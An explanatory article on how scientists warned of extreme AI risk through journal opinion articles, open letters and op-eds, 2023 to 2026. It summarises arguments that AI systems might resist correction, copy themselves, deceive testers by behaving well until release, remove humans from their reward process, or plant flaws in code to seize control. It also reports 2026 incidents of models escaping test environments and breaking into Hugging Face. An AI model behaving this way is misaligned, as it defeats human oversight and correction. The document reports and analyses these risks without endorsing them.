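# Journal opinion articles, open letters and op-eds as ways for scientists to warn about AI risk

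## What journal opinion articles, open letters and op-eds are

Scientists who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have warned the public mainly through opinion articles in scientific journals, open letters that many people sign, and opinion pieces in newspapers and magazines. The current run of warnings began in March 2023, within weeks of the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

The articles, letters and op-eds covered here warn of extreme AI risk, meaning the possibility of very large harm from advanced AI, including mass misuse, loss of human control and human extinction. Such warnings are hard to check in advance because they concern systems that nobody has built yet and a kind of event that has never happened. Experts can also disagree about what smaller accidents show. After AI models broke out of their test environments in 2026, around 400 scientists called for an international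 body to oversee containment, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributed the incidents mainly to engineering failures, as Reuters reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Readers who cannot test a warning judge it by who makes it, where it appears and who reviewed it before publication.

The same few people and organisations appear repeatedly in these articles and letters. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the standard textbook on AI with Peter Norvig. The Future of Life Institute is a campaigning non-profit founded in 2014. Its co-founders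 include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype, according to Fortune (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit led by Dan Hendrycks, does both research and advocacy.

### Journal opinion articles

A journal opinion article makes an argument in a scientific journal without reporting new research. Researchers outside the journal's staff usually write and sign it, and the journal's editors decide whether to publish it. Most are a few printed pages long. Whether outside experts review the article before publication depends on the journal and the editor.

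A research article in the same issue reports something its authors measured, proved or built, and describes their methods so that others can repeat the work. Outside experts, called referees, examine it before the editors accept it, a process called peer review. It can also be longer. In a post for authors, *Nature Communications*, a sister journal of *Nature*, set the limits for a research article at 5,000 words of main text, ten figures or tables and 70 references. The post also listed Comments among the content that the journal's editors commission. *Nature* makes a similar distinction. Researchers can submit research articles and reviews through an online system, but many other sections take no unsolicited work, according to the publisher's help page, *What submissions does Nature Portfolio Journals accept?* So a scientist who wants to publish a warning often has to interest an editor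 first.

Journals publish opinion under several names, and the differences affect what a reader can infer. Science, the American weekly, has a section called Policy Forum for articles on where research overlaps with law and government. Outside authors sign these articles, cite sources and usually propose something for governments or institutions to do. Science printed 220 of them between 2011 and 2015, a little under one per issue, so space is scarce. Its editors can ask outside experts to read a draft, but there is no experiment to examine, so those experts can judge only whether the argument is coherent and the citations support it. Two of the main warnings about AI appeared in Policy Forum within weeks of each other: *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024).

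In a Nature Comment, as in a Policy Forum, outside authors argue a case under their own names. Comments appear in the magazine part of Nature, near the news. They can cover a wider range of subjects than Policy Forums, including anything that concerns scientists, such as how they fund, publish or teach their work. Nature's editors commission many Comments and usually do not send them to referees.

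An editorial gives the view of the journal itself. Nature's staff write its editorials and nobody signs them. *Editorials*, in The Scientist, quoted critics who disliked unsigned editorials at journals generally, partly because anonymous authors escape accountability and partly because readers tend to give an unsigned piece more authority than it deserves. In June 2023 Nature ran an editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. Someone who knew only that the piece had "appeared in Nature" could easily have mistaken a staff opinion for a research finding.

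### Open letters

An open letter, or signature letter, is a public statement whose force comes from the people who sign it, most of whom did not write it. The word "letter" is used loosely. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is labeled "Open Letter" although it is one sentence long and addresses nobody in particular.

A small group writes the text of an open letter. The staff of the Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, then wrote the pause letter, which asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. All the other signatories learned of the letter when they were asked to sign it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The organisers of an open letter decide when the text is ready and put it on a website without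 going through an editor.

Open letters vary widely in length. The extinction statement has 22 words. The superintelligence statement of October 2025, a call for a conditional ban on building AI that outsmarts people, has about 30. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has about 600, excluding footnotes.

Organisers may consult experts on the wording, but no independent referee has to approve the argument. The checks that organisers describe are on the signatures. The Center for AI Safety says in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it confirmed each signatory of the extinction statement by email or personal contact. That makes it likely that Hinton really signed, but it doesn't establish whether the statement is true.

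Organisers decide who may sign a letter based on what they want the list of names to prove. *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), the containment letter that LeCun declined to sign, lists 420 people, nearly all with academic titles and institutions. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of July 2026, was signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta who wanted the American government to be able to slow AI if necessary, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Trade unions, churches and campaign groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) as organisations. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacks the safety claims of the AI company Anthropic, lets any visitor to its website sign through a form and confirm by email.

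Open letters and journal articles can be hard to tell apart. In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues posted an early version of their Science article as a preprint, a paper released before a journal accepts it. A headline on the Canadian news site BetaKit called it a letter with 24 signatories. Those 24 people were co-authors, who take responsibility for the text in a way that people who only add their names to a letter do not.

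### Op-eds

An op-ed is an opinion piece in a newspaper or magazine by someone outside its staff, usually a single author. According to a column on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, the modern form dates from 1970, when the New York Times opened a page for outside opinion under its editor John B. Oakes. The name is short for "opposite the editorial page", because op-eds faced the page that carried the paper's own view.

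An outlet's opinion editors choose which op-eds to print, and they mostly look for clarity and general interest. Under Scientific American's *Submission Instructions*, an outside author sends a pitch with a draft, or at least the opening paragraphs, and the piece must state a clear view and support its claims with evidence. Op-eds do not go to referees, so the editors do any checking.

Most op-eds are short. Chicago Policy Review accepts commentaries of up to 1,500 words and prefers 800 to 1,000, according to its *Commentary Submission* page. It is a policy journal, not a newspaper, but the range is a fair guide to what a newspaper page can hold. Magazines and websites can run longer pieces, including some of the best-known AI warnings.

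An op-ed author does not need a scientific post. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) in Time, has worked on AI risk for two decades outside universities. Ian Hogarth, who published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) in the Financial Times, was a technology investor. Scientists who write op-eds therefore appear alongside people with other kinds of credentials, and readers have to tell them apart by the short biography at the end of the piece.

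### Audience, authority, speed and exposure to hype charges

In practice, these publications differ in whom a warning reaches, why anyone should believe it, how soon it can appear and how easily critics can dismiss it as hype. The same scientists often use more than one of them. Bengio co-wrote both Science articles, advised on the pause letter and signed the extinction statement, so who was speaking cannot explain all the differences in how those warnings fared.

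A text's audience includes both the people who read it and those who hear of it second-hand, from a news report, a colleague or a politician. A journal's direct readership is narrow. *Nature Pitch Guidelines* (Maher, 2024) describes Nature's main audience as working research scientists, with a broader readership around them. Scientific American, by contrast, wants outside authors to show that they can write for the general public. For an open letter, the second-hand audience probably matters most, since few people visit an advocacy group's website unprompted. Most people who know of the pause letter presumably heard about it through the press.

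A warning's authority is what gives readers grounds to believe it when they cannot check it. A journal article gets some of its authority from the editors who selected it and from the referees, if there were any. A letter's authority comes from the number and standing of its signatories, and an op-ed's comes from its one author's name and the outlet's reputation. None of this is evidence that the warning is correct, and standing in one field may not carry over to another. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* include Sheldon Lee Glashow, whose Nobel Prize in physics shows that he is a distinguished scientist but gives readers little information about his knowledge of machine learning.

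Speed is the time from a decision or an event to publication, and the choice of starting point can change the result. When a warning responds to news, speed can be measured from the event, whose date is usually public. Otherwise, it should be measured from the authors' decision to write, but they seldom disclose that date. Preprints make the publication date ambiguous too. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues made their argument publicly available in October 2023, but it did not appear in a journal until the following May.

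A hype charge accuses a warning of exaggerating what AI can do, misusing evidence, serving the AI industry or drawing attention from present harms. Such a charge can do damage whether or not it is fair, so how exposed a warning is to the charge is a separate question from whether the warning is hype. The extinction statement was clearly exposed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it, and the Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether it was a marketing ploy. Within days of the pause letter's appearance, the Future of Life Institute had published answers to common questions about it, including whether it fuelled AI hype.

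### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

The pause letter is dated 22 March 2023, but Fortune's report on it came out on 29 March. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters dates the superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025. This looks like a mistake, because a newsletter from the institute and an AFP story published by SpaceDaily, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), both give the release date as 22 October.

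| Document | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter | Signature letter | 22 March 2023 |
| Yudkowsky in Time | Op-ed | 29 March 2023 |
| Hogarth in the Financial Times | Op-ed | April 2023 |
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement | Signature letter | 30 May 2023 |
| Nature, editorial on AI doomsday talk | Unsigned journal editorial | June 2023 |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, early version | Preprint | October 2023 |
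| Cohen and colleagues in Science | Journal opinion article (Policy Forum) | April 2024 |
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in Science | Journal opinion article (Policy Forum) | May 2024 |
| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence statement | Signature letter | 22 October 2025 |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Signature letter | March 2026 |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Signature letter | 28 July 2026 |
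| *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* | Signature letter | 13 October 2026 |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Signature letter | 18 November 2026 |

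## How a warning becomes a journal opinion article

On 24 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, 24 researchers released a seven-page paper on the dangers of advanced AI. Science printed a version of it the following May, with a new title, a 25th author and several new demands. The earlier texts are still online, so anyone can compare them with the printed article.

The October text was *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023). CHAI (2023), Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced it as a consensus paper. In a comment under a web copy, one co-author called it the first joint expert statement on what governments and technology companies should do, other than pause AI. The pause letter had centred on a halt, and the extinction statement had called the risk a global priority but proposed no measures. The printed version,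 *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), fills four pages of Science. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress [Linkpost]*, reproduces long passages from it.

### The argument

Bengio and colleagues begin with the pace of progress. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten. Four years later, AI systems could write software, generate realistic images and help steer robots. Companies were racing to build general-purpose systems that match people at most mental work, and they had enough cash to make their largest training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger. AI was also speeding up AI research by helping programmers and collecting data.

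Bengio and colleagues see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. They note that AI had already overtaken people at strategy games and predicting how proteins fold, and that software can absorb more knowledge than a person and run as millions of copies. They conclude that AI might outperform people in many critical fields "within this decade or the next". The lack of a known barrier does not show when or whether this will happen, and they claim only that it is possible. In the printed article, they add that they do not know for certain how AI will develop.

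They then describe what could go wrong. AI could deepen social injustice and weaken people's shared understanding of what is true. Criminals and terrorists could misuse it, and a few powerful groups could use it for automated warfare, mass manipulation and surveillance. The authors give the most space to the danger that people could lose control of autonomous AI, meaning systems that plan and act in pursuit of goals.

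Loss of control starts with a system that has the wrong goal. Someone might choose a harmful goal deliberately, but Bengio and colleagues also describe two ways a system could end up with the wrong goal by accident. First, developers train many systems with a reward signal, a score for good behaviour. The score usually captures only part of what the developers want, so the system learns to raise the score instead of doing what they intended. Second, the training data cannot cover every situation, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue something else in a new situation.

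A capable system with the wrong goal might resist correction. It could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy itself onto other computers. The October text says this could end in large-scale loss of life and even human extinction.

The step from a wrong goal to a system that nobody can stop is the hardest to support. The authors point out that computer worms have long spread and avoided detection, and that AI is getting better at hacking, social manipulation and planning. Worms show that people can lose control of software, but they are weak evidence about a system that plans, because worms do not plan.

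The article also describes how people could lose control of AI without any plotting by the AI. Companies, governments and militaries may hand important decisions to AI because it is faster and cheaper than human staff. Those that keep paying people to check its work may lose out to those that don't. This argument depends on ordinary competition, so a critic who is sure that AI will never scheme still has to answer it.

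The rest of the article explains why researchers and governments are not ready. Researchers cannot yet explain how large models reach their decisions, predict how they will behave in new situations, or detect all their dangerous abilities before release. More capable models are also better at giving false answers that look convincing. The authors argue that making AI more capable is unlikely by itself to solve some of these problems. In the Science version, they estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. Governments regulate medicines, banks and nuclear power, but their rules and institutions for AI are much less developed.

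### What the authors ask for

The demands have specific addressees:

- Large technology companies and public funders should spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.
- Regulators should require developers to register their most advanced systems and report incidents. They should also protect whistleblowers and monitor the use of supercomputers.
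- Developers should let outside auditors work on site, inspect a model's internals and retrain it to see what it can do. This access should begin when development of the model begins.
- Developers should carry the burden of proving that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits.
- Governments should prepare to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict what those systems may do unsupervised, and halt their development if worrying abilities appear.
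- Until regulation is complete, companies should make "if-then" commitments, which set out in advance the safety measures they will take if a model shows a particular dangerous ability.

The one-third figure, which the printed article keeps, is the easiest demand to remember and probably the hardest to enforce. In the October text, Bengio and colleagues describe it as comparable to spending on AI capabilities, but they give no calculation for it and don't define which work counts. A company could reach one-third by including the filters that stop a chatbot from swearing, which would do little about loss of control.

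A developer would write a safety case to prove that its plans are safe. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a structured argument that uses evidence and falsifiable claims to identify the hazards and explain why the system will not cross certain limits. They borrow the idea from aviation, medical devices and defence software. Regulators would set the acceptable level of risk and employ experts to examine the case.

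The authors also want some rules to take effect automatically when AI reaches certain levels of ability, and to relax if progress slows. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about timing, because someone who expects slow progress can support a strict rule that they think will rarely apply. But it works only if regulators can measure the relevant abilities reliably, and the authors warn that present tests can easily miss problems.

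### What changed between October and May

The authors revised the text at least twice. The first revision kept the original title. They then posted a longer version of the journal article as the last preprint.

| | October 2023 | Science, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* | *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* |
| Authors | 24 | 25 (Trevor Darrell joined) |
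| Length | Seven pages, about half of them references | Four pages, plus an online supplement |
| References | 59 | About 15 in print, 95 in the last preprint |
| Controlling autonomous AI | "will pose unprecedented control challenges" | "may soon pose unprecedented control challenges" |
| Existing rules for AI | No framework comparable to those for other technologies | Frameworks "far less developed" than those for other technologies |
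| Outside access to models | Before deployment | From the start of development |
| Burden of proof | Absent | On developers, who write safety cases |
| Response to worrying abilities | "pause development" | "halt their development and deployment" |
| Budget share for safety | At least one-third | At least one-third |

Overall, the predictions became more cautious and the demands became stronger. The authors changed "will" to "may soon" when writing about control, and removed deception from their list of skills AI was improving at. They also replaced a flat statement that nobody knows how to align AI with complex values with a more specific account of reward signals and training data. A few changes made the predictions less cautious. In October they wrote that AI "may not need to plot for influence" if people hand influence over to it, and in Science they wrote "will not need to".

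The journal's editors and referees may not have caused these changes. Bengio and colleagues had already replaced "pause" with "halt" in the first revision. That revision also included a clause saying that companies should have to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, which was later expanded into the printed passage on safety cases. The softer "may soon" came later, possibly because of a referee's comment, an editor's request or the authors' own second thoughts.

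World events explain at least one correction. In October 2023 the authors could reasonably write that AI had no governance framework comparable to those for medicines or nuclear energy. In the next few months, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the US president issued an executive order on AI, and the European Union agreed on its AI Act. The authors cited all three in the last preprint and changed the sentence to say that AI governance lagged behind.

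Other material was cut for lack of space. The October text had a passage about AI assistants that write much of the world's code, and warned that future systems could plant weaknesses in that code and later use them to take over banks, media and militaries. The printed account of how AI might escape control omits this passage, although the last preprint still cites a source on AI-written code. The printed article often refers readers to the online supplementary materials ("SM") for evidence, so someone who has only the four printed pages cannot check many of the claims.

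### What four pages make possible

A journal article of this length can explain how a harm would come about, which the extinction statement could not do in one sentence. The Center for AI Safety kept its statement short because experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief text could open up discussion. The two texts can support each other. The extinction statement is the first reference in the last preprint of the Science article, which could start from the premise that many experts were worried and discuss what should be done.

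Four pages also leave room to say who should do what. *Engaging Policy in Science Writing*, a study of five years of Policy Forums, assessed each article's policy content by looking for a stated proposal or position and the people and actions involved. Bengio and colleagues do well by that measure. A newspaper column could argue briefly for one of their proposals, perhaps the budget share or the safety cases, but hardly for all of them.

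The reference list lets a sceptical reader test individual claims. For the claim that companies could afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, Bengio and colleagues cite the annual report of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022. They compare this with an outside estimate that training GPT-4 cost $50 million, and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the whole process cost more than $100 million. Alphabet's holdings could have paid for about 1,100 projects at $100 million each. This supports the claim about money, but it doesn't show that enough chips or electricity existed for a run of that size, or that the result would be much more capable.

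The last preprint also lists the authors' outside interests. Shai Shalev-Shwartz was chief technology officer of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and Gillian Hadfield had advised OpenAI on policy from 2018 to 2023. The co-author who commented on the October version had said that industry took no part in the paper. That may be fair if it means that no AI company helped write it, but the disclosures show that some authors had worked closely with industry. Open letters rarely give this much information about the people behind them.

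### What the format costs

Each additional co-author makes a text harder to agree on, and agreement was difficult even with 25. An open letter can have hundreds of signatories because they only accept or reject a finished text. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman died in March 2024, two months before publication, and the others kept him on the list of authors. A co-author posting on the Alignment Forum as JanB, apparently in reply to a question about this, said they had looked into academic norms and keeping him seemed to be the standard choice. JanB also recalled that the other authors had no further chance to approve the final edits.

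The article is also less blunt than some of its authors. The word "extinction" appears once in the main text of the October version, at the end of a long paragraph, and the abstract of the printed version refers to "irreversible loss of human control". Stuart Russell was much more direct in comments to the press, quoted in SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*. He called it "utterly reckless" to make AI more capable before learning how to make it safe, and complained that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies. Remarks like these work well in a news story, but the article's two dozen co-authors would probably not all have accepted them.

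### A narrower and blunter article

How bluntly an article warns may depend more on the number of authors and the breadth of the subject than on the journal. Seven weeks earlier, Science had published *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a three-page Policy Forum that argues for banning one kind of AI and mentions extinction risk in its first sentence. Three of its five authors (Bengio, Hadfield and Russell) also worked on the longer article.

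Long-term planning agents are AI systems that choose actions for their effects far in the future. Many would come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and learns to repeat those that bring reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that if such an agent plans much better than people do, and its goal is to receive as much reward as possible, then anyone who might withhold the reward is an obstacle. The agent therefore has a strong incentive to remove people from the reward process if it gets the opportunity. Other long-term planners have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people could interfere with their plans.

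Testing is unlikely to reveal the danger, because an agent that can plan far ahead may recognise a test, behave well until it is over, and act differently after release. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

Readers can reject this conclusion without rejecting the reasoning about incentives. They may doubt that developers will build agents that care about reward in the way the argument requires, since a system trained with reward does not necessarily make reward its goal. They may also think that researchers will learn to inspect an agent's internal workings, so that safety no longer depends on watching its behaviour. Regulators would also need a definition of "sufficiently capable" that they could apply before the agent exists.

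The two articles agree more than they first appear to. In the longer one, Bengio and colleagues also distrust tests, and say that no one should treat powerful new systems as safe merely because nobody has proved them unsafe. If a developer must prove a system is safe, and no available test can prove it, the developer may not build it. For the agents that worry Cohen and colleagues, a strict burden of proof would therefore amount to a ban. But Bengio and his 24 co-authors did not have to call it a ban, and someone who opposes bans could still support their proposal.

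### What the citation counts show

Scopus, a large database of academic publications, had recorded 232 citations of the Science article by Bengio and colleagues by 31 May 2026, and 32 of the one by Cohen and colleagues by 27 July 2026. Both articles had been out for a little over two years, so age explains almost none of the gap.

A citation shows that someone knew of an article and found a use for it, often a small one. A researcher who begins a paper by saying that advanced AI may be dangerous needs something to cite, and a broad article with Bengio and Hinton at the top of the author list is a convenient choice. The narrower article by Cohen and colleagues is relevant to fewer sentences, but its proposal can still get attention when someone cites it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites it for the view that developers should never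 build agents with certain capabilities, before making its own proposal for regulation.

Citation counts also include self-citations and citations by critics, and they may miss papers that cite only the 2023 preprint. A researcher can add to the count by copying the reference from another paper without reading the article. Citation counts are an even poorer measure of political influence. If a minister's adviser read the passage on safety cases and put the idea into a bill, the Scopus total would not change.

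## How signature letters are written, signed and launched

The organisers of an open letter usually settle the wording with a few advisers, approach well-known people privately, publish the text with the initial signatures and then let others sign. Each step affects what readers can infer from the list of names. The pause letter of March 2023 is a useful example because its organisers explained their decisions publicly and its launch went wrong.

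### The pause letter, step by step

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the letter and kept its demand narrow. The six-month halt would apply only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, so other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market. The staff hoped the companies would use the time to agree on safer ways of working, and thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They also listed six other measures, including official oversight of both very capable systems and large pools of computing power.

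The demand was imprecise because the letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Two days after the launch, the Future of Life Institute explained that a pause could apply to training runs above a certain amount of computation, but it did not name an amount, so a company that wanted to comply would have had to pick its own threshold.

*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of early signatories, reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in the industry weeks before the letter was published. One reason to start with famous people is that their names attract others. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he saw potential for public impact "given the main signatories". He signed even though he thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons.

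The Center for AI Safety recruited people for the extinction statement in much the same way. In the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported that the center first showed the text to a few prominent experts. One was Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The text then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it.

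The Future of Life Institute planned to launch the pause letter under an embargo, an agreement by early readers not to publish a text before a set time. Someone shared it on social media too soon, and pranksters added false names before the institute was ready to check them. The names included Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, the president of China, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Few readers would have believed that Xi had signed, but LeCun was more plausible because his fellow Turing Award winner Bengio had signed.

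The institute then started to verify new signatories. By 31 March it said that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not vouch for the rest. Verification gets harder as a list grows. The Center for AI Safety could contact a few hundred people individually, but the pause letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months.

An automatic check takes less work than a manual one but proves less. For example, a reply to the confirmation email for *The MisAnthropic Statement* shows that someone controls the address, but not that they hold the job they entered in the form.

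The companies did not pause. Two months later, Roose described many of their leaders as racing to build AI faster than their competitors. But the letter attracted attention, including complaints from researchers whose work it cited. The institute also pointed to two developments in the week of the launch. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, called on governments to adopt an ethical framework for AI. The center made its request so soon after the letter that it had probably been working on it already. The letter more plausibly influenced UNESCO, because the institute said the agency had used it to press member states for faster progress.

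### What a signature tells a reader

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied why people had signed the pause letter. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through a form. The interviewees came from five continents and included active researchers, retired academics, law professors and chief executives.

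Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any signatory had expected one. Most also did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" and wanted to deal with dangers that already existed. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

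Some people who signed an open letter proposing an AI moratorium had reservations about it. They signed because they thought companies were developing AI too quickly, and they wanted somebody to take notice. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter helped cautious companies justify their caution. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference without them. Joe Kwon, an AI researcher, would have been happy for the moratorium to fail if the letter drew public attention to the risks.

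The interviewees worried about disinformation, emotional attachment to chatbots, job losses, weapons and the power of a few large companies. They disagreed about the letter's central demand, though the list of names does not show this. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought it was unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

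Struckman and Kupiec's results cannot show what share of all signatories held each view. They wrote the paper for a university course, and no referee reviewed it. Only about a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and they were more likely to contact people at MIT. Signatories with reservations may have been keener to reply because they had something to explain. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, when there was still no sign of a pause, so some people may have remembered being more sceptical than they were when they signed.

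People who are concerned about present harms don't necessarily dismiss the risk of extinction. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, talked to the students about propaganda, careless engineering and systems that pursue badly specified goals. A month later he signed the extinction statement.

The individual quotations are more reliable than the generalisations, because the interviewees approved how the paper represented them. The quotations show that not everyone who signs a letter wants what it asks for. A verified signature shows only that a particular person was willing to be publicly associated with a text, not which parts they believed, how strongly, or what they hoped would happen next.

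Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Kupiec that he had weighed up the letter and agreed with it on average. Someone can agree on average with a 600-word letter while rejecting several of its important claims. That is harder to do with a single sentence, so a signature on a very short statement shows more clearly what the signer accepts.

### Saying less to get more signatures

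A shorter letter can also attract more signatories, because every extra claim or demand gives people another reason to refuse. Some people declined to sign the pause letter because they thought it asked for too much, and others because they thought it asked for too little. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, refused because he thought a six-month moratorium would not help unless the whole world stopped, including China. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused because he thought only a government ban would be enough.

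The Center for AI Safety avoided both objections by leaving policy out of its extinction statement, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks told Roose that a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He wanted to unite experts who were worried about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them.

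This worked. Hassabis signed, although he would have liked another sentence about the benefits of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. The Center for AI Safety noted that Meta's leaders had not. The signatories also included researchers who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and AI professors at Chinese universities.

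The statement did not call for any specific action, so it is hard to judge by what governments or companies did next. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge, according to the preamble quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. A belief is common knowledge when many people hold it, each knows that the others hold it, and each knows that the others know this too. An AI researcher who privately feared extinction might have kept quiet to avoid looking eccentric, without realising that many colleagues felt the same.

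By this standard, the extinction statement did well. Hendrycks described it as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Hassabis later said that it had made AI safety a legitimate subject for debate, because people could now answer anyone who cited LeCun's doubts with a list of serious people who disagreed with him. But the statement contained no advice for governments on what to do.

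### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried to combine a short text with a strong demand. Its statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement does not say who would decide that these conditions were met, or who would enforce the prohibition.

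Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with people who rarely appear on the same list. They included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been America's most senior military officer, signed as well, as did two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry. No leader of an AI company had signed by the end of that month, according to the explainer *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

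Even the statement's supporters described its demand differently. The press release appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a page dated five months after the launch. In it, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says experts want to ban superintelligence, while Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the prohibition is permanent unless researchers can find a way to build superintelligence safely and the public accepts it. Optimists and pessimists about safety research can therefore sign the same statement while expecting very different results.

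The institute published a poll of Americans the same day. 64 per cent said that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark told the press that 95 per cent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The published figures don't support this, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

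News reports also described the demand imprecisely. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported a call to suspend work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that performs many tasks better than humans. That is a lower bar than outperforming everyone at most tasks, so suspending AGI development would stop more research. Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* mentioned a "global slowdown", which sounds milder than a prohibition. Even when a statement is short enough to quote in full, many people will know only a journalist's paraphrase.

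The statement did not stop the companies. Nine months later, more than a thousand of their staff wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

### A request from inside the companies

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories feared that automated research would make AI progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing that progress, but did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause". Even so, the Australian publication Information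 Age reported that they had "begged" the government to slow AI development.

Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A senior employee's signature does not necessarily commit the employer, and Meta's position was less clear. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

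A copy of the launch-day list, posted online by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google, 62 at Meta and 18 elsewhere. It would be misleading to treat the total as a survey of the industry, since nearly half the signatories worked for Anthropic.

The list also included 267 anonymous signatories, identified only by their employer. Anonymity protects people who think signing could harm their careers. But outsiders cannot ask an anonymous person whether they really signed, so they have to trust the organisers' checks.

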